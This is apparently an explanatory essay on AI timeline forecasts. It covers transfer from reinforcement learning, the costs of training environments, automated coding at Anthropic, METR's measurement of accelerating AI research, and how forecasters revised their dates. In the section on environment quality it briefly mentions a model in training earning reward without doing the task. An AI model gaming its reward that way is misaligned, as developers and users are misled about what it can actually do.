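Two further results from Aggarwal and colleagues limit how far a developer can take this. In a separate experiment, a strong judge raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average across a range of tests from 13.3% to 31.8%, but a small specialised judge lowered it to 9.5%. The small judge had agreed with human markers on 83% of a difficult set of answers, so a judge that usually agrees with humans can still make a model worse. The gains were also largest when the judge was much more capable than the model in training.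 When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own attempts, its average on the five contests reached 38.8%, and extra training as a judge did not help. A leading developer has no stronger model to use as a judge when it trains its best one, although it can give the judge reference answers or more time to think.

### What it would cost to train on everything

Agents also need training environments to practise in. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program, where each task comes with a prompt and a grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them, and found that demand was growing quickly for environments that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

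SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, and that developers reuse them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Most individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one computer-use environment can contain hundreds of them.

The compute used to train a model on a task may cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. They sell environments and were arguing that developers should spend more on each task, so they had an interest in a high figure. They also used the customer price for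 tokens, which is probably well above the developer's own cost.

These prices give a rough estimate of what it would take to train on everything. Suppose that human jobs consist of 1,000 skills, and that each environment costs $300,000 to build and holds 200 tasks at $1,000 each. Adding $2,400 of computing power per task brings the total to $980,000 per environment. Suppose also that 50 teams work in parallel and each takes three months to build an environment. The number of skills, the number of teams and the building time are invented.

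| Skills that one environment covers | Environments needed | Total cost | Time to build them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $980 million | 5 years |
| 10 | 100 | $98 million | 6 months |
| 100 | 10 | $9.8 million | 3 months |

Money is not the obstacle, even in the first row. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which $980 million is about nine days' spending.

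Time is a tighter limit. A developer could hire more teams, but Barber and Denain's interviewees said that maintaining quality was the hardest part of growing. Managers have to check that contractors aren't handing the work to a language model, and that a model in training can't earn the reward without doing the task. One person called many of the website copies on sale buggy and useless.

The number of skills a model learns per environment is a measure of transfer, so the plan to train on everything still depends on transfer. But it needs much less than the hope that training on mathematics will teach a model to run a business. In this example, going from one skill per environment to ten saves four and a half years, while going from ten to a hundred saves only three more months. So spillover between similar tasks, such as one spreadsheet job and another, would be enough.

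The result is far more sensitive to the number of skills. If jobs consist of a million skills, because every company does things its own way, one environment per skill would cost $980 billion. Even with a hundred skills per environment, the work would cost $9.8 billion and take 50 teams 50 years.

### Whether jobs can be broken into skills

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the second list of skills is closer to the truth. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that if AI is close to learning as people do, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed" (Patel, 2025). He argues that people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. If models will soon learn on the job too, drilling them in Excel beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

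He illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said image classification was a standard problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and that human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without a special training process.

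In an earlier essay, Patel (June 2025) compared the way people instruct language models to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and fails, the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Even with better notes, no student would learn to play this way. Patel acknowledged that models adapt within a session, but said they lose most of what they learned when it ends.

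The argument that jobs require learning on the spot is stronger than the argument based on what developers buy. A company whose customers want spreadsheets done now would pay for spreadsheet training even if it expected a much better learner in two years. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of separately for each user. Developers would buy training environments whether or not AGI is close, so their purchases are weak evidence either way.

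Patel put his objection to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of literary text, generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to the data. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise more broadly too, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

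He also thinks models already have a form of learning on the job, because they can adapt to what they read in a context of up to a million tokens. He was 90% confident that there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerned work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he said Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation to such tasks. He gave no measurements, and the value of the company he runs depends on his being right.

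One weakness in the comparison with GPT-2 is the supply of data. OpenAI only had to collect data that already existed on the web, whereas someone has to build each training environment. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* estimates that reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of years' worth of task experience before it generalises in this way. Mechanize, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu run, would profit from supplying that experience. It proposes having models rebuild existing software, because the original program shows exactly what the copy should do, but it concedes that writing thorough tests still takes a lot of work.

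Small experiments have so far given Amodei's view little support. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on checkable questions from many fields improved conversation hardly more than training on mathematics alone. But all of those questions had short answers, so the training covered many subjects but few kinds of work. A fairer test would leave one kind of work out of training and measure performance on it as the developer adds 10, 100 and 1,000 other kinds. If Amodei is right, performance should eventually rise steeply, whereas Patel would expect it to stay low until the developer trains on that work too.

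Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in a comment on Patel's June essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking. Developers can also compensate for slow learning, because once a model learns a skill, millions of copies can use it.

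### From a saturated benchmark to an automated coder

Developers would not need to train models on every skill if the one they targeted sped up progress on all the others. This argument has three steps, each of which could fail separately: developers will first automate the programming at an AI company, this will make AI research much faster, and the faster research will solve whatever still holds models back, including learning on the job.

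The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used a method called benchmarks and gaps to get from a benchmark score to an automated coder. It began with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, which a program can score and an expert can attempt in a day. The forecasters extrapolated the scores to estimate when AI would match the best people on these tasks. They then listed how real work at an AI developer is harder. Projects last longer and involve much more code, feedback is less readily available, and engineers have to handle several projects at once. An automated coder must also be fast and cheap enough to replace them.

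The forecasters estimated how long each gap would take to close at the recent pace of progress, and added time for gaps they had not thought of. They expressed the estimates as ranges and ran many simulations to get a distribution of dates. The simulations also allowed for AI tools speeding up the work. For example, if AI saturates the benchmark in January 2026 and the gaps add up to 30 months at the recent pace, the automated coder would arrive in July 2028. If AI tools make progress 25% faster, the gaps would take 24 months and the date would move to January 2028.

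This method shows why a targeted success can leave a forecast unchanged. Suppose the developer saturates the benchmark six months early by practising on similar tasks, and none of the improvement transfers. The saturation date moves six months earlier, but the remaining gap grows by six months, so the automated coder arrives no sooner. A forecaster who moves the saturation date but keeps the old gaps will shorten her timeline by mistake.

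Nobody has measured the gaps, so their sizes are judgements. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, said that at the pace of progress at the time, the gap between saturating benchmarks such as RE-Bench and fully automating engineering was unlikely to be less than a year and could plausibly be a few years. It also noted that METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least that long in May, so time horizons grew faster than the trend suggested. This is much weaker evidence about how long it will take to get from saturating benchmarks to fully automating engineering.

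### How much automated programming speeds up research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to assess who had led it.

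Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%, when it probably already wrote most of their code. Amodei agrees that the share of lines is a weak measure. In his interview with Patel, he distinguished writing 90% of the lines from doing 90% of an engineer's whole job, which includes setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, even though Claude's share of the work has risen, and the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview was short-lived.

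Limits on computing power help explain how so much automation can have so little effect. Suppose that the steps between a research idea and its result happen one after another, with programming taking 40% of the time, running the experiments 40%, and deciding what to try and interpreting the outcome the remaining 20%. These shares are invented for illustration.

| What AI speeds up | Time left, compared with before | Overall speed-up |
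|---|---|---|
| Programming, 5 times faster | 68% | 1.5 times |
| Programming, instant | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Programming and research decisions, both instant | 40% | 2.5 times |

Even instant programming would not double the pace in this example. Redwood Research similarly concludes that AI can speed up engineering quite a bit before the rate of AI progress changes much. It still expects that fully automating AI research would probably make progress far faster, and it sees this possibility as a reason for substantially shorter timelines.

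The table may understate the effect, because better code can make experiments cheaper, and a developer with unlimited programmers could attempt projects it would otherwise never start. Developers' computing power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on it was increasing fourfold each year. But that growth already contributes to the current pace of progress, so only faster growth would count as an acceleration.

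Some AI research tasks suit the usual training well, but research judgement is harder to train this way. Barber and Denain mention environments in which the model tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which can be scored by timing the run. Finding out whether a research direction will still look worthwhile at a hundred times the scale may take months and a great deal of computing power, and each answer is a single data point. Unless people keep making these decisions, the plan to automate AI research therefore depends on some transfer to this kind of messy work, even though it was supposed to work without transfer.

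Patel doubts the last step most. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will discover how to give machines that ability, a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that if developers believed in this plan, they would not need to teach their models to make PowerPoint slides. As with the spreadsheet training, though, a developer might want the revenue from slides while it works on automating research.

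An *AI 2027* co-author answered him in a comment under the June essay. He expects algorithmic progress to accelerate once AI can do all the programming, and to accelerate further as AI takes over the rest of the research. An advance in learning on the job that intuitively seems due in 2032 would then come later in the year the automated coder arrives. The reply is consistent, but it assumes strong acceleration, which limits on computing power might prevent.

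In his comment, Greenblatt says he expects AI to automate AI research fully before it matches the best people at learning from few examples, because developers can make up for slow learning with more data and computing power. He also estimates that a person's brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs will soon use about 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as the brain with a similar amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough to produce systems far beyond human ability.

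A forecaster can combine the three steps by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that developers will automate programming within five years, a 50% chance that this would greatly speed up research, and a 60% chance that faster research would then supply the missing abilities in time. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21%. If an impressive programming score raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises only to 27%. If evidence that research had sped up instead raised the second figure from 50% to 90%, the total would rise to 38%.

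## How forecasters changed their timelines

A forecaster who multiplies several probabilities can shorten her timeline by raising any one of them, so a new date alone doesn't show why she changed it. Many forecasters published dates before and after the main results of 2024 to 2026, and most also gave reasons. Those reasons help show whether they changed their beliefs about transfer or were responding to other news about AI.

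### The survey that was open when o3 arrived

AI Digest's survey opened about three weeks before OpenAI announced o3 and closed a month after, so AI Digest could compare forecasts submitted before and after the announcement. The later forecasts were generally higher. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI puts the earlier median forecast for the end of 2025 about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7% and the later one about 10 points above it, which implies a rise from roughly 11% to roughly 51%.

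The later respondents overreacted a little but came much closer to the result, so o3's score was useful for predicting later scores on the same test. The survey doesn't show whether o3 also shortened people's timelines, because AI Digest published these comparisons for its questions about 2025 but not for its question about high-level machine intelligence.

The survey did not randomly assign people to answer before or after the announcement, and news about o3 may have drawn a different kind of respondent. AI Digest also updated the reference scores on its form several weeks after opening it, so some respondents saw newer numbers than others. The exact size of the change is therefore unreliable, but a rise of about 40 points on one question is hard to explain without o3.

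| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. The result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

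Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, so respondents were fairly realistic about their uncertainty. The large miss on Cybench was partly due to an error in the form, where AI Digest gave the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1.

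People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner. The two groups' mean scores were +0.059 and −0.014 respectively, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

The same respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, little more than half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. Patel had remarked that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him, with revenue as a possible exception.

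### Equal scores, dates decades apart

Lifland trusts benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI much more than Erdil does, and he expects AGI much sooner. His median was around 2031 when he discussed the disagreement. An episode of Patel's podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu is titled *AGI is still 30 years away*.

Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps method starts with scores on RE-Bench, then accounts for the gaps between the benchmark and real-world work. A sceptic can accept the same score as Lifland and still think that most of the distance to AGI lies in those gaps.

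Suppose both forecasters expect the benchmark to saturate in 2026. One adds 5 years for the remaining gaps and the other adds 29, so their dates are 2031 and 2055. If the benchmark saturates a year early, each might move by up to a year, but they will still be about 24 years apart. They would learn more from a result they predict differently, such as whether an AI system can run a profitable shop. Wiblin says he would make a very large update towards AGI if Andon Labs' businesses began to compete successfully with human managers.

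### The time-horizon trend behind many of the updates

Many of the published updates rely on METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. It grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the first pace and 8 at the second, so a forecaster has to decide which pace to extend.

She also has to choose a success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The longer figure is 10.7 times the shorter one, or about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon will take about 14 months to reach today's 50% horizon.

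Retrying doesn't close this gap. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks will always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so an employer who dismissed all the human staff would have nobody to do the last third.

Ryan Greenblatt used an 80% horizon of one month as the point where automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the following two years. The 80% horizon had already reached three hours by April 2026, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes. Counting a month as 167 working hours, it needs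 another 5.8 doublings from there:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months | March 2028 |
| 170 days | 32 months | December 2028 |
| 7 months | 41 months | September 2029 |

The forecast date moves by a year and a half depending on the doubling time, which the forecaster can choose without any view about transfer.

Some forecasters expect the doublings to get faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 5.8 doublings would take 18 months instead of 23, and an unlimited number would fit into 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that such acceleration would make doubling times average half of his expected 170 days before the one-month mark. He put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. The existing data fit a steady doubling time well, so this disagreement is largely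 about what happens when models become general enough to handle tasks of any length.

It is also unclear what horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list this as a major weakness of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to one. If the milestone needs a horizon of one year instead of one month, reaching it takes another 14 months at a four-month doubling time.

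METR's tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models accurately. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of METR's estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. By July 2026, Wiblin could say only that the best models often completed tasks lasting 12 to 24 hours. In March, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI coming soon, and that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends. When a test becomes too easy for models, that can remove a reason to expect long timelines, but it isn't strong evidence that timelines are short.

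### The longer timelines of 2025

At the start of 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was July 2031. By January 2026, when Wiblin reviewed the year, it had moved to November 2033, 28 months later.

Wiblin's first explanation was that reinforcement learning in reasoning models transferred only weakly to tasks outside the training. People in the industry had hoped for more, partly because models trained to follow instructions had learned to do so for almost everything users asked. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his own timeline as a result, because broad transfer had been one plausible route to very rapid progress and he now considered it basically ruled out.

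Wiblin also pointed to the cost of progress, relying on Ord's estimates for longer thinking and reinforcement learning, and to older worries, including that models can't learn on the job. He inferred all these reasons from discussion in the industry, not from a survey of Metaculus forecasters, and said he was not very confident in the explanation.

In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the first change implies that he considered the year's evidence about half as likely assuming automation arrives by the start of 2029 as assuming it doesn't.

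He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might already have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours. Progress was faster than usual in 2025, when the horizon doubled about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but it was too slow to reach eight hours. The acceleration might also have been a one-time jump when o3 came out. He therefore thought an 80% horizon of one month was about four years away, and gave it only about a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2028.

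Even that horizon would not have met his milestone. He expected the step from one-month benchmark tasks to fully automated research engineering to take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research to take another 3 to 18 months. The two-year estimate is a form of doubt about transfer, because it allows for a large gap between benchmark tasks and real engineering. But he changed his forecast mainly because models had improved more slowly than he had thought possible on programming, the kind of work developers were training them to do, and he did not say that the gap had grown.

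The AI Futures Project pushed its timelines back the most in December 2025, when it replaced its forecasting model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. It describes this as a delay of about four years, and attributes it to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the old model had not represented in detail. Wiblin instead says that the earlier model neglected how AI improvements become harder to find over time, and that correcting this added one to two years.

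The four-year figure exaggerates how much the forecasters changed their minds, because it compares a date in the scenario with the output of a forecasting model. When they published *AI 2027*, they already expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the scenario. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and that they now thought AGI was likely to arrive between 2029 and 2032. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 36 months.

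### The shorter timelines of 2026

By April 2026, forecasters were instead shortening their timelines. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). They consider this milestone reached when a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the time, their model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much progress this would require, so a faster trend on mostly checkable software tasks could directly bring the date forward.

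Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year between January and July. In January, he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but he thought it imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

He gave five reasons for shortening his timeline. Useful coding agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, AI revenue had grown faster than almost anyone predicted, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research. Claude Mythos Preview had brought progress forward by about three months, and longer thinking had cost less than he feared. His main reason for lengthening his timeline was that models performed poorly in messy work. METR's trend had continued as he expected, so it didn't change his forecast.

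Revenue is useful to forecasters because customers are unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on models they find useless, and because their money pays for more computing power. Wiblin says Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. But much of the excitement was about coding agents, so revenue could have grown quickly without models getting much better at messier work.

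The AI Futures Project added revenue and coding uplift to its methods in August. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Lifland and his co-authors prefer it to the time horizon. They subtract 1 from the uplift and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling they would work 2 times as fast, and after two, 3 times as fast. This measure is closer to the milestone than a test score, but the forecasters still have to judge how much engineers really gain. Their August timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

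### A panel that still expected 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that does 90% of non-physical work better than experts in the top tenth, at no more than five times the human cost. The median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it would be later if it included the chance that AGI takes longer.

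Lee contrasts the panel's forecast with one in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October 2026, the report predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The panel's forecast is far easier to check, although checking it may take decades.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its shorter-term forecasts with what happened. He had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

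Forecasters who expect AGI in 2050 because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly should shorten their timelines after errors like these. Those who share Erdil's doubts about what scores mean have less reason to, but the revenue forecast is harder for them to dismiss, because it was also too low and doesn't depend on how well a benchmark represents real work.

The most extreme forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians had not yet formally validated the result. A correct proof would show that the researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics. It would be weaker evidence about progress in management or nursing, because verifiers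 work especially well in mathematics.

Todd thinks he was too slow because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable when the speed-up could have been either a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress, but the faster trend continued.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

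On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, after 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's internal capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

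These results challenge the reading that Wiblin found most likely in July, that progress had returned to its earlier rate after Claude Mythos Preview. The difference comes largely from models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a single jump, but that the unreleased models make this explanation untenable. He also says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

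Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The pace of progress had only doubled, so either the employees overestimated their gains or other parts of the research limited progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a speed-up in overall progress as much more important than an equal speed-up in employees' work.

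On 10 November, they estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

All the forecasters on the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would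 arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to get these dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performed gave late 2027. All three methods depend on data from Anthropic, so if its recent progress is unusual or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates could be wrong together.

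The team's full model gave the earliest date, with a median of February 2027. This forecast used only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Filtering simulations is a standard way to use new evidence, but it works poorly when the original model gave that evidence a very low probability. If fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations fit the evidence, the forecast depends on unusual simulations that the forecasters had little reason to examine closely. The poor fit may instead mean that the model was built wrongly. Lifland and his colleagues looked for errors but reached no firm conclusion, and the date moved later when they also required the simulations to match the smaller speed-up estimated for May.

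### How much of the movement came from transfer

The stated reasons allow a rough division, although nobody can assign an exact number of months to each cause.

| Change | Role of new beliefs about transfer | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus lengthening, 2025 | Probably substantial, but inferred from industry discussion | Expensive thinking time, costly reinforcement learning |
| Greenblatt's lengthening, August 2025 | Small | Slower progress in software than he had thought possible |
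| AI Futures lengthening, December 2025 | None stated | Changes to the forecasting model |
| Wiblin's shortening, July 2026 | Slight, towards a later date | Coding agents, revenue, AI research, a larger model, cheaper thinking |
| AI Futures shortening, November 2026 | Indirect | Faster AI research at Anthropic |

New beliefs about transfer had their largest effect on forecasts in 2025, when they led forecasters to lengthen their timelines. Forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026 for reasons other than a discovery that training on mathematics and programming improves performance at everything else. In July, Wiblin still listed the size of this effect as one of the four biggest unknowns in forecasting AGI, and said that outsiders knew almost nothing about it.

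The success of coding agents is the hardest cause of the changed forecasts to classify. Wiblin's two explanations for that success are direct training on long tasks and fewer mistakes at each step. Both can justify an earlier date for the automated coder, but neither shows that the same models are close to managing a business.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that AI time horizons vary widely even within software. The 50% time horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research had expected it to be about 4 times as long. On a random selection of internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon was a third to half as long as on METR's tasks. Together, these figures make the horizon 40 to 60 times as long for easily checked programming as for ordinary work at an AI company. Redwood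 Research still expected faster progress than it had before, partly because AI had become more useful at a lower level of capability. It did not think the gap between METR's tasks and internal work was growing rapidly.

Computing power affects the shape of a forecast as well as its median. Wiblin expects the AI industry to use a huge share of the world's chips by about 2030, after which it can no longer grow quickly by taking chips from other industries. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress may slow. A forecaster who accepts this argument should put more probability on the years before about 2032 and on a long tail of later dates, and less on the years just after 2032, though her median may hardly change.

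Transfer still matters for the November forecasts because METR's evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear goals. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade. The acceleration might also look larger than it was if Anthropic's records understated earlier progress. Faster-rising scores on well-specified tasks support an earlier date for automated programming. But replacing human researchers also requires good judgement about which experiments to run, and automating all white-collar work requires progress on many other messy jobs.

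The forecast for white-collar work covers much the same ground as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, since both leave out physical jobs. Yet one team gives AI at least a 35% chance of being able to do white-collar work before 2028, while the panel's median was 2050. The panel answered six months before METR published its findings, so some members may since have changed their minds. But people who distrust benchmark scores could accept everything METR measured and still expect AI to take decades to master white-collar work. They would change their forecasts only if METR found a similar acceleration on work that nobody can grade automatically.
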